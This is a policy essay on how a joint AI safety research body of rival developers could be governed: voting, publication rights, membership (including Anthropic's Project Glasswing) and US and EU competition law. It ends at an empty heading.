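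Three of the four observatory groups gave members seats according to their contributions, whereas ATLAS gives each institute one vote. A joint AI body could use both systems, with votes weighted by contribution on the budget and equal votes on research. ATLAS already separates these decisions, with a resources review board for the budget and a collaboration board for research, although the resources review board seeks consensus instead of weighting votes by contribution.

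Independent directors can make a board much more likely to approve sensitive studies. If three of them join six company directors, and each of the three approves a sensitive study with probability 0.9, the study's chance of passing by simple majority (now five votes out of nine) rises from 42% to 86%, even though the companies are as reluctant as before. Under unanimity, its chance would fall slightly because three more people could block it. A proposal to add independent directors is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the voting rule.

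Outvoting a company does not guarantee its cooperation. If five members vote to study the sixth member's model, the sixth can delay access, send an old version or leave, unless it has already signed a binding agreement on access.

A company also has some legitimate reasons to veto a study. A paper might describe an attack that still works or reveal how the company protects its model weights. A veto limited to security would cover such cases without letting a company block a study because it is embarrassing. Suppose each of six members has a real security objection to 2% of proposals. If the objections are independent and nobody abuses the veto, 89% of proposals would avoid a veto, compared with 53% if members could refuse for any reason at the rate in the first example.

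Companies would be tempted to call almost anything a security risk, so someone else should judge their objections. A small panel of security experts could review the evidence in confidence and decide within, say, 30 days. It could also remove a dangerous detail and let the rest of the study go ahead. If the company can fix the flaw, its veto should expire once it has had time to do so.

### Scientific leaders or policy leaders

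Policy staff hold most seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board. They can negotiate for their employers, but a large research programme also needs leaders who can choose between technical methods.

At NASA, the US space agency, project managers are engineers who control the money and schedule, while a project scientist advises them and speaks for the researchers. If the manager wants to save weight by removing an instrument the scientists need, the project scientist can appeal to a scientific official at headquarters. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues found that managers usually had more power during construction, but the scientists always had their own route to higher authority.

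A joint safety body could divide its leadership between a scientific director and an operations manager. The director would propose the research programme and defend it before the board. The manager would run the computers, contracts and security, and could replace late suppliers. Company policy staff could still negotiate the body's budget and its relations with governments. If one person had to do all of this, urgent negotiations would probably leave too little time for the science.

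The participating researchers could elect the scientific director, as at ATLAS. If each researcher had one vote, a company with 300 safety researchers could outvote a university with five. Giving each research team one vote would help, provided that companies could not gain votes by splitting their teams.

### Rotating or permanent heads

Electing a head for a limited term gives every member a chance to provide one without obliging the others to accept a weak candidate. It also makes it easier to replace a head who favours an employer. Taking turns, with Google providing the head one year and Anthropic the next, looks fair, but Japan's privilege at ITER shows the risk of giving a member the right to a post before anyone knows whom it will choose.

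A two-year term is short for research that may take five. ATLAS manages partly because much of its work continues under other leaders, and partly because it prepares successors. The head of its publications committee, for example, first serves a year as deputy, according to SOMMa's *Aurelio Juste elected Chair of the ATLAS Publication Committee*. A joint safety body could elect a scientific head for three or four years and keep a permanent operations manager. The manager would know how everything works, but that knowledge might give them more influence than the elected head, so the board should review the manager's appointment from time to time.

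### Seconded or own staff

Staff on loan from companies bring recent knowledge of frontier models and take what they learn back with them. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, borrowed more than half of its technical staff. But *How do consortia organize collaborative R&D*, a study of US research consortia, found that direct competitors were more likely to pay outsiders to do their joint research. Using outsiders may prevent leaks, but members also learn less from one another.

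Whether to use engineers seconded from the member companies or the body's own staff can depend on the job. Seconded engineers would be valuable for improving monitoring software because they know how agents behave in daily use. The body's own staff would be better placed to compare the members' monitors and report which works worst, since they would not be going back to one of the companies.

Senior managers should not be on loan from member companies, because they would have the same divided loyalties as ITER's deputy heads. For other staff on loan, the joint body could fix the length of the loan in advance and write their performance reviews. This would make it harder for a company to recall a researcher just before an awkward result or punish her for it afterwards.

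### Who may stop an unwelcome result

Scientific collaborations differ widely in how they control publication. Particle physicists usually publish together. The 2012 ATLAS paper on the Higgs boson listed 2,932 authors in alphabetical order. Such collaborations also commonly decide what members may announce to outsiders. In the space projects that Warnow-Blewett and colleagues studied, each team decided what, when and where to publish. Teams that reached different conclusions almost always published them separately, without trying to agree.

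Collective control suits particle physics because one team's error could discredit everybody, and no institute loses customers over a finding. Collective control would be much riskier for research on the members' own products. Requiring every company's consent would stop nearly all sensitive papers in the example above, and researchers who expected this might never write them.

CERN's founding treaty requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so member states cannot decide case by case whether to release a finding. A joint AI safety body could put a similar duty in its charter, with an exception for dangerous details. Its staff would then have to justify keeping a result secret, rather than having to justify publishing it as company researchers normally do.

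The procedure could be fairly simple. Suppose a joint team finds that one member company's monitor misses 40% of the cases in which agents disobey their instructions. The team would send the company a draft of its paper and allow 30 days for corrections. If the company showed that the team had used an outdated version of the monitor, the team should repeat the test. If the company objected that the paper would help attackers, the security panel would decide which details to remove. If it only disagreed with the conclusion, it could publish a reply alongside the paper.

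The scientific director should not be able to stop the paper alone either, since a director who needs the company's next contribution may also want to delay publication. Researchers could appeal to the independent directors if publication stalled. When the panel removes something, the researchers should say so in the paper and give the general reason.

Some findings should reach other companies before the public. If the missed cases came from a flaw that rival companies' monitors shared, the team would warn those companies at once and publish after they had repaired it. The charter would need to set a publication deadline, because a company could otherwise keep the result private by never finishing the repair. If a repair was impossible, the panel could allow the team to publish the failure rate without explaining how to cause the failure.

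## Who is admitted and what members must share

A warning about a flaw in monitoring software protects only the companies that receive it. If twenty developers use similar software and a joint safety body warns only its six members, the other fourteen stay exposed. But sharing the warning with more companies could also increase the risk that it reaches someone who would exploit the flaw.

### A small group or a wide membership

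A small group of leading developers can agree quickly, and its members can judge each other from experience. It is also better at keeping secrets. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a particular secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six members (1 − 0.99⁶), 39% with 50 and 87% with 200.

A wide membership brings in people who know things the leading developers do not, such as how a hospital or a power company uses AI. It also gives the body more legitimacy, because small developers have reason to distrust even a good safety test if six larger rivals wrote it in private.

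The body can share some information with only some of its members. Security teams often use the traffic light protocol to label how widely information may be shared. Red information is for named recipients only, amber is for people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, green is for the wider security community, and clear is for anyone. A joint safety body could use red for a jailbreak that still works, green for a test that detects it once members have fixed their models, and clear for general advice on preventing similar attacks. These labels let a large body share sensitive information with a few members, but the others may find that they are paying for a body that tells them little. Whoever restricts information should therefore have to give a reason and a date for reviewing the restriction.

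### Four ways to choose members

When a group publishes its membership criteria, a company knows in advance what it has to do to join. The Frontier Model Forum publishes criteria on a company's models, safety record and willingness to contribute. A company that is turned down can point to the criterion it thinks it met. But existing members still have to decide what counts as a good safety record, and they may be stricter with a close competitor. That would be harder if an independent panel decided on applications and gave written reasons.

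Invitation by a lead company is faster, because the company picks partners it trusts. This suits an emergency, when a delay of a few weeks could do more harm than a poor choice of partners. But outsiders cannot tell why one company was admitted and its competitor was not.

Open applications let a research body admit candidates it would not have thought to invite. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium, for example, recruited its 200 or so founding members through a public call for letters of interest. But a body that takes open applications needs staff to check them, and applicants may have to wait.

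Observers can follow a body's work but cannot vote. CERN lets some non-member countries and organisations attend council meetings and receive documents as observers. Observer status would suit a government institute that must not appear to answer to companies, or a developer that does not yet meet the safety criteria. Members might save their frankest discussions for closed sessions, so the charter should specify which meetings observers can attend.

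### How Anthropic chose its partners for Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The project protects software from AI-assisted attacks and does not study how to make AI models safe in general, but it is the clearest recent case of a lead company choosing its partners.

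The partners were to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic would report publicly on the lessons within 90 days. A partner could therefore repair its own software with Anthropic's help and tell the others nothing. Such free riding matters less than it usually does in research, because the repair benefits everyone who uses the partner's software.

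According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. By Anthropic's count, the first group had already found over 10,000 serious flaws, but checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

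Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, noted that the original group did not include OpenAI, Meta, Oracle or smaller cybersecurity companies. She also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which infrastructure was critical. As a member, Google could secure its browser before its competitors secured theirs. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group, according to S&P Global. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quoted a senior Federal Reserve official who said that banks of all sizes were concerned about access. The standard Anthropic gave in June addresses part of Singh's complaint but does not explain why Meta was left out at first, since an attack on Meta's software could affect far more than 100 million people.

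European governments had no access at first either. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers met to discuss the problem, and that the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. CEPA's opinion article *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* attributed the exclusion to American distrust of allies, the risk of fines under the EU's AI Act, and the lack of a secure European testing body like Britain's. But by the start of June the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). That suggests the obstacles were less fixed than the CEPA article implied.

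On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A joint body with members in several countries would need such controls, because without them one order could stop everyone's research.

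In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a scheme that takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Who can apply | Main use | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and checking flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
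| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

The scheme also publishes what evidence applicants must provide. A small security-testing firm without industry accreditation can qualify for the middle level if, among other things, it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. This gives the smaller firms that Singh mentioned a route to membership. Anthropic reviews applications for the top level with US officials, so admission to that level is partly a government decision.

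Anthropic invited partners first and opened applications six months later, which was reasonable for an urgent problem. It has also suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for the work. A lead company that founds a joint safety body this way could set a date for handing over admissions.

### What rivals are willing to do together

How much members have to share affects who will join. In *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, Oxley and Sampson (2004) examined 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and involved companies in electronics or telecommunications equipment. Of these, 63% only did research, while the rest also made or marketed products together. They expected competitors to keep to research, because joint manufacturing and marketing reveal working knowledge that contracts protect poorly.

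They used two rough measures of rivalry: whether partners had the same main industry, and whether their headquarters were in the same country. They then estimated how each changed the probability that an alliance went beyond research, allowing for the partners' technical similarity, whether any was a market leader, and several other factors. For an alliance that would otherwise have a 50% chance of going beyond research, their estimates imply that the chance falls to about 29% if the partners share a home country, and about 30% if they share an industry. The evidence for the home-country effect is strong, but the industry effect is much less certain because only 28 of the alliances brought together companies from the same industry.

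Competitors seemed especially reluctant to market products together. None of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing alone had partners from the same industry, compared with 15% of the research-only alliances. Alliances without a market leader were more likely to be broad, perhaps because companies that were behind had less to protect and wanted to catch up. Whether partners had worked together before made no detectable difference.

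Leading AI developers mostly sell similar products, and many are American. They are therefore likely to accept joint tests and basic research more readily than work close to a product launch, and a body that required them to share everything might lose the market leaders first. However, the study shows only what companies agreed to do, not how well it worked, and it leaves out rivals that were too suspicious to form an alliance. Companies from different countries may also market products together to reach each other's customers, so fear of leaks may not explain the whole result.

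Oxley and Sampson thought that even in pure research, partners could hardly avoid giving away hints about their plans, figures that a rival can compare with its own, and the names of staff worth hiring.

### Open-weight developers and companies with weak safety records

An open-weight developer that learns of a jailbreak from other members cannot repair the copies of its model that people have already downloaded, so members may hesitate to send it details of an attack. But it needs those details to protect its next model, and its published models are useful to safety researchers, who can study their inner workings without asking permission. A joint body could admit such a developer if it promised to run the body's tests before publishing any weights, while it can still prevent misuse.

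Refusing a company with a weak safety record stops it from using membership as proof of good conduct, but also excludes a developer whose models may need the most work. Provisional membership would be a compromise. For example, a company that has never published its safety test results could join for a year if it agreed to publish them and let an outside evaluator repeat some of the tests. During that year, it would have access to the shared tests but not to other members' incident reports. If it met the conditions, it would become a full member.

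The body should judge applicants on conduct that outsiders can check, such as whether a company tested its last three models before release. It should apply the same standard to existing members, since a safety rule for newcomers alone would look like a way to keep out competitors.

### Chinese developers

A dangerous model can cause harm far from the country where it was built, which is a reason to work with Chinese developers. The companies and their governments also have reasons to be careful. Bucknall and colleagues suggest four criteria for deciding which research geopolitical rivals can do together, and apply them to four areas of research. The criteria are whether the research could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive technology, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

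| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive technology | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Possible, for example when inspectors enter a data centre | A partner could hide a way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Little direct harm, but partners may bend standards to suit themselves |
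| Shared infrastructure | Possible | Less likely, because all partners can use it | Depends on the system | Backdoors or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible | High for hacking, low for bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not rule out the harder two. Verification can limit what each side learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To prevent a partner from hiding a weakness in verification software, developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws.

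Evaluations are riskier partly because good testers try to bring out everything a model can do, and a rival that learned their techniques through joint testing could use them to improve its own products. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk.

The criteria compare only risks, not benefits, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. Protocols mostly record what experts already know, so agreeing on them produces little new research. Verification is a better topic for a research body because many of its methods are still at an early stage.

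Sharing can also go one way. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited too, because an accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans. A joint body could similarly give Chinese companies a method for stopping AI agents from copying themselves, if the method revealed no commercial secrets.

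Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. Admitting Chinese developers as full members would be much harder than co-writing papers. Frontier Model Forum members use its confidential channel to detect copying of their models in China, and an order like the one of June 2026 could bar Chinese staff from American models altogether. A separate, open project on verification would avoid both problems.

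### Universities and non-profits

Universities and non-profits can supply researchers who have no product to sell. Few can pay a large fee or offer a frontier model, so they would have little influence if votes or access depended on such contributions. Their researchers also need to publish; a doctoral student who has to keep two years of work secret, for example, may struggle to find an academic job.

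Admitting research teams for single projects would help. Each team would agree in advance which details it might have to withhold, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak, and would be free to publish its method and overall results. Security requirements could still be an obstacle. Anthropic's upper two levels of access require background checks, devices the organisation controls, and login methods that resist phishing. A bank may already have all of these, but a university department whose students use their own laptops probably does not. The joint body could lend such a team secure computers.

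Non-profits that evaluate models may also depend on members for income. The body should publish these payments and bar evaluators from judging companies that pay them for other work.

### What members contribute and how to protect it

Members can contribute in several ways, and each needs different terms.

- A fee in proportion to sales, with a minimum and a maximum, would keep the cost manageable for small companies. Members could pay each year's fee in advance, so that nobody could withhold money in the middle of a project.
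- Staff on loan learn about rivals' unreleased models. The body could bar them from working on a competing model for a few months after they return.
- Computing power is useful only if the lender cannot take it back before a product launch. The agreement should fix the dates and require a lender that cancels to pay for replacement chips. It should also prevent the lender from inspecting what others run on them.
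- Access to models can range from sending questions to a public version to studying the weights on the developer's own computers. The body should grant the lowest level a project needs, keep a record of every use, and forbid members to train their own models on the answers.
- Incident reports are comparable only if members agree on what an incident is. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases rely on news articles, so private reports could fill a large gap. Members should remove customers' names and conversations before sharing them.
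- A company should keep the patents it already owns but let other members use them for joint research. If the research itself produces a patent, all members could use the invention for safety without charge, and the inventor could still charge for other uses.

Some results need protection because they could help attackers. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details of many flaws that software makers had not yet repaired. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from it. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed. A joint body could use the same method to prove that it knew about a dangerous result by a certain date without revealing the result. If the body also had to publish the document by a deadline, it would be harder for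 it to quietly drop an embarrassing finding.

### Compulsory sharing in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA, required its laboratories to share results almost immediately. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that large laboratories should automatically release assembled stretches of DNA longer than 1,000 letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. These rules, known as the Bermuda Principles, kept the data free for everyone and helped the laboratories coordinate, because each could see what the others had covered and check their work.

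The project's funders enforced the rules. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the human sequencing and made rapid release of the data a condition of their support. A laboratory that held back its data risked losing its next grant, and anyone could check the public databases to see whether it was releasing data on time. Patents were harder to control because US law let universities patent inventions they made with federal money. The National Institutes of Health therefore discouraged patents on raw sequences but did not ban them.

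The principles faced several challenges. Germany, Japan and France had policies that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. A private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome too. It combined the free public data with its own, which it released on more restrictive terms. Scientists who produced the public data also worried that others would use it to publish the main discoveries first. In 2003 a meeting in Fort Lauderdale supported continued rapid release. It also asked users to let the producers publish the first full analysis, though users already had the data and could ignore the request.

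A joint AI safety body could copy the automatic deadline. For example, if members had to send each other their test results within seven days, nobody would have to decide whether a result was too embarrassing to share. Releasing some results to the public immediately would be unwise, because a working jailbreak is more likely than a stretch of human DNA to help an attacker.

Enforcement would also have to work differently. AI companies pay for their own research, so no funder can threaten to withhold a grant. The body could instead withhold other companies' results from a late member until that member caught up. Hidden incidents would be harder to detect because outsiders have no public database to check for gaps. An assessor embedded in a company could compare a random sample of its internal records with the reports it had sent.

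### Leaving and expulsion

A company that leaves should lose its vote and its access to shared computers and all later results. It should delete other members' confidential information and remain bound not to disclose it. But it should keep the right to use safety methods it helped to develop, because removing a working safeguard would put its customers at risk.

Members that leave should also give notice and finish the work they have promised. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council declared that it intended to end cooperation with Russia when their agreement expired in November 2024. That gave other institutes over two years to prepare to take over the work of Russian teams. Six months' notice might be enough for a body that mostly runs tests, but a member that supplies half the computing power should give more.

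The penalty for breaking the rules has to outweigh the gain. Suppose membership is worth 2 units a year to a company, which could gain a one-off 5 units by secretly training its model on a rival's answers. If the other members were certain to find out, a two-year expulsion would lose the company 4 units, so it would still gain by cheating. A three-year expulsion would lose it 6. If members caught only half of such cheats, the expected loss from a three-year expulsion would fall to 3, and expulsions would have to last more than five years to outweigh the gain. Better records of who uses each model would help members catch more cheats, which would allow shorter expulsions.

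Lesser offences should have penalties short of expulsion. A member that is late with a payment could lose its vote until it pays, and one that hides an incident could lose access to others' incident reports for a year. Expulsion would be for serious breaches, such as copying a rival's model or leaking a flaw that companies have not yet fixed.

Anthropic can limit or withdraw access to its cybersecurity scheme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it act quickly, but in a joint body the members who decide might gain from removing a rival. The body's director could suspend access immediately, and independent directors could then hear the company's side and make a final decision within 30 days.

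Even an expelled company should receive urgent warnings, with enough detail to repair its models but nothing about how rivals' systems work. Its customers did not break the rules, and anyone who successfully attacks its models may use them to harm people with no connection to the company.

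## What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals that would leave customers worse off. A joint safety research body is an agreement between rivals. Most joint research is lawful in the United States and Europe, but companies risk breaking the law if they also agree on what to sell or when to sell it.

### The US rules

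Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, describes the two ways courts decide what is unreasonable:

- Some agreements between competitors are illegal outright, or "per se". They include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. The court does not ask whether the agreement did any good.
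- Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

Two developers might agree never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford more safety research. Felstead points out that a court could treat this as ordinary price fixing, despite the good cause. If the same companies instead split the cost of a test for deceptive models, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably allow it.

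Section 1 covers only agreements. A company that delays its own model because it looks dangerous has not made an agreement, even if a rival then does the same. Felstead applies this to OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need a rival's consent to assist that rival, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

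The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, but only the department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and competitors, who bring most cases. Private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their loss. Felstead thinks courts would uphold most safety collaborations, but a company may still decide that joint research is not worth the risk of such a lawsuit.

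### What the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects

Congress passed the first version of this Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust lawsuits were discouraging joint research. The Act doesn't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act, but it gives research partners three advantages. Courts must judge their joint venture under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can limit the damages they might owe. If someone sues them without reasonable grounds, they may recover their legal costs.

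The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research information. Felstead concludes that the definition would probably cover companies that design attacks on AI models together or exchange technical benchmarks.

Notification is voluntary and fairly simple. Partners that choose to notify must tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture is for within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must also report changes in membership within 90 days. The government publishes a short notice, but the partners do not have to hand over their research.

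If a court found that a venture had cost customers $100 million, partners who had not notified the government of the venture could owe $300 million, while those who had would owe $100 million plus interest and legal costs. This limit covers only the activities described in the notification, so if a body registered as a testing project and then discussed prices, the limit would not apply to those discussions.

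The Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product or divide a market, and exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. Felstead notes that the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or performing a contract. If engineers at two companies with no contract discuss a jailbreak by phone, a court would probably still apply the rule of reason, but the Act would not require it to. Companies can close this gap by signing a general research agreement before they need it.

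### The EU rules in brief

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and customers receive a fair share of those benefits. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research agreements. Competitors can qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. All partners must have access to the final results, and they must remain free to do their own research in other fields, and in the same field once the project is over. They lose the exemption if they fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output.

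The leading AI developers may well have a combined market share above 25%. That would not make their joint research illegal, but the companies themselves would have to show that its benefits justified it. If they misjudged this, each could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide sales.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had used legitimate technical meetings to avoid competing on how clean their cars would be. AI companies would take a similar risk if they agreed that none would offer stronger safeguards than the others.

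### Joint safety work in order of legal risk

No court has yet ruled on joint safety research by AI companies. The order below follows from Felstead's analysis and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which distinguishes exchanging technical warnings from discussing release dates, training budgets and the pace of development.

| Activity | Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a shared test that anyone can use | Very low | Members might design it to favour their own models |
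| Paying outside researchers from a joint fund | Very low | Members might agree to cut their own research |
| Warning one another about jailbreaks | Low | The warning might include customers' names or product plans |
| Testing one another's released models | Low | Members might agree on how to respond |
| Exchanging confidential results on unreleased models | Moderate | Results can reveal what a rival will sell, and when |
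| Agreeing on safety thresholds for release | High | The thresholds might delay products or exclude competitors |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Very high | Courts may treat the delay as a limit on output |

Joint safety research carries less legal risk than an agreement to delay releases because it usually benefits customers without taking anything away from them. Six companies that develop a better monitor together can each still release their next model whenever they like. If they also agree to wait six months, customers go without six new models during that time, and no company can win business by being ready first. Holland & Knight advises companies to promise joint investment in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

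An agreement between competitors to delay might be illegal even if they have a good safety reason for it. In 1978 an American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Felstead tests the point on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model fails a test for dangerous abilities and all the leading developers pause similar work. The legal risk depends on how they come to pause:

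1. Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk.
2. The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court would ordinarily call this illegal outright.
3. Each company signs a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This still works much like a joint limit on output, but an independent auditor and fixed criteria would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
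4. A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break antitrust law.

For the third version, the companies could cite a 1984 case about American college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sport cannot exist unless its teams agree on rules. The comparison is not very strong, since companies already sell AI models without an agreement to pause. They would have to persuade a court that nobody could safely sell the most advanced models without such an agreement.

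An agreement can still break competition law even if its members call it research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, which had agreed in the 1950s to work together on reducing exhaust pollution. It alleged that they had used the arrangement to hold back pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies would run a similar risk if they set up a joint monitoring project and agreed that none of them would install a better monitor until all were ready.

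### Where the law stood in December 2026

From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Two AI companies might have qualified for the second zone if three rivals had similar programmes, but a body that included all the leading developers would not have, because no such rivals would have remained outside it. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers much.

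The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and told companies to consult the statutes and past cases instead. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026), the agencies thought the guidelines no longer reflected modern business or recent court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

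In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidelines and asked whether companies needed more advice on subjects such as sharing data. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July newsletter article from AI Central, reported that the comment period had closed and no replacement guidelines had been issued. There was still no public sign of any in early December.

The agencies may act sooner on the narrower question of sharing technical information about security threats. In 2014 they issued a statement that sharing such information about cyber-attacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust work, said in September that the administration was considering an update to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The 2014 statement is a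 good model for warnings about jailbreaks, which resemble warnings about computer viruses, but it leaves open whether companies may discuss release dates.

Congress was also considering an exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cited a report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Kitson expected Congress to prioritise military spending after the November elections, which would give the proposal a better chance than most AI legislation. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,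 2026). If the final version leaves out the exemption, its supporters will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses.

The government had not taken any AI company to court over safety cooperation. But when asked in April about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working together to stop others from copying their models, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said the department monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

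### The dispute over a waiver

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he asked the government to help rival companies discuss it. According to the Los Angeles Times's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption. Three days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company's existing safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, and compared it to cooperation between airlines.

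Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because they seem to have been discussing different activities. Lehane was defending talks that, according to Asianet Newsable, appeared to be about safety rather than slowing development. Amodei also wanted companies to consider common limits on computing power for training and on using AI to improve AI. Those limits would affect what each company could build, so they carry much more legal risk than joint research.

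Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that an exemption was necessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and said on 17 September that none had asked.

Ferguson was more hostile. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and that the companies were "asking for barriers to entry". He made the same point with his "moat digging" remark. Suppose three leading developers agree on a safety test that costs $20 million per model and persuade Congress to make it compulsory. They can easily afford the test, but a start-up may have to give up. An exemption would also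 prevent the start-up from challenging the agreement in court.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a competitor, made a similar complaint. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, he argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could preserve their advantage by letting them set the rules for everyone else. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts among lawmakers and other small technology companies.

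Their complaint applies mainly to compulsory standards, such as those the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might set. It is weaker against research, because a free, published test saves a start-up from having to write its own. But research can also protect market leaders if they keep the results to themselves. If business customers insist on a monitor that only six companies have, a seventh may struggle to sell its model even if nobody has agreed to exclude it.

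A narrow waiver would also be hard to word, because companies discussing whether a new model is safe enough to release are also discussing when a competitor's product will reach the market. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than joint research requires, and the dispute over it could delay a modest protection for sharing warnings, which many more people might accept.

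### The subscribers' lawsuit

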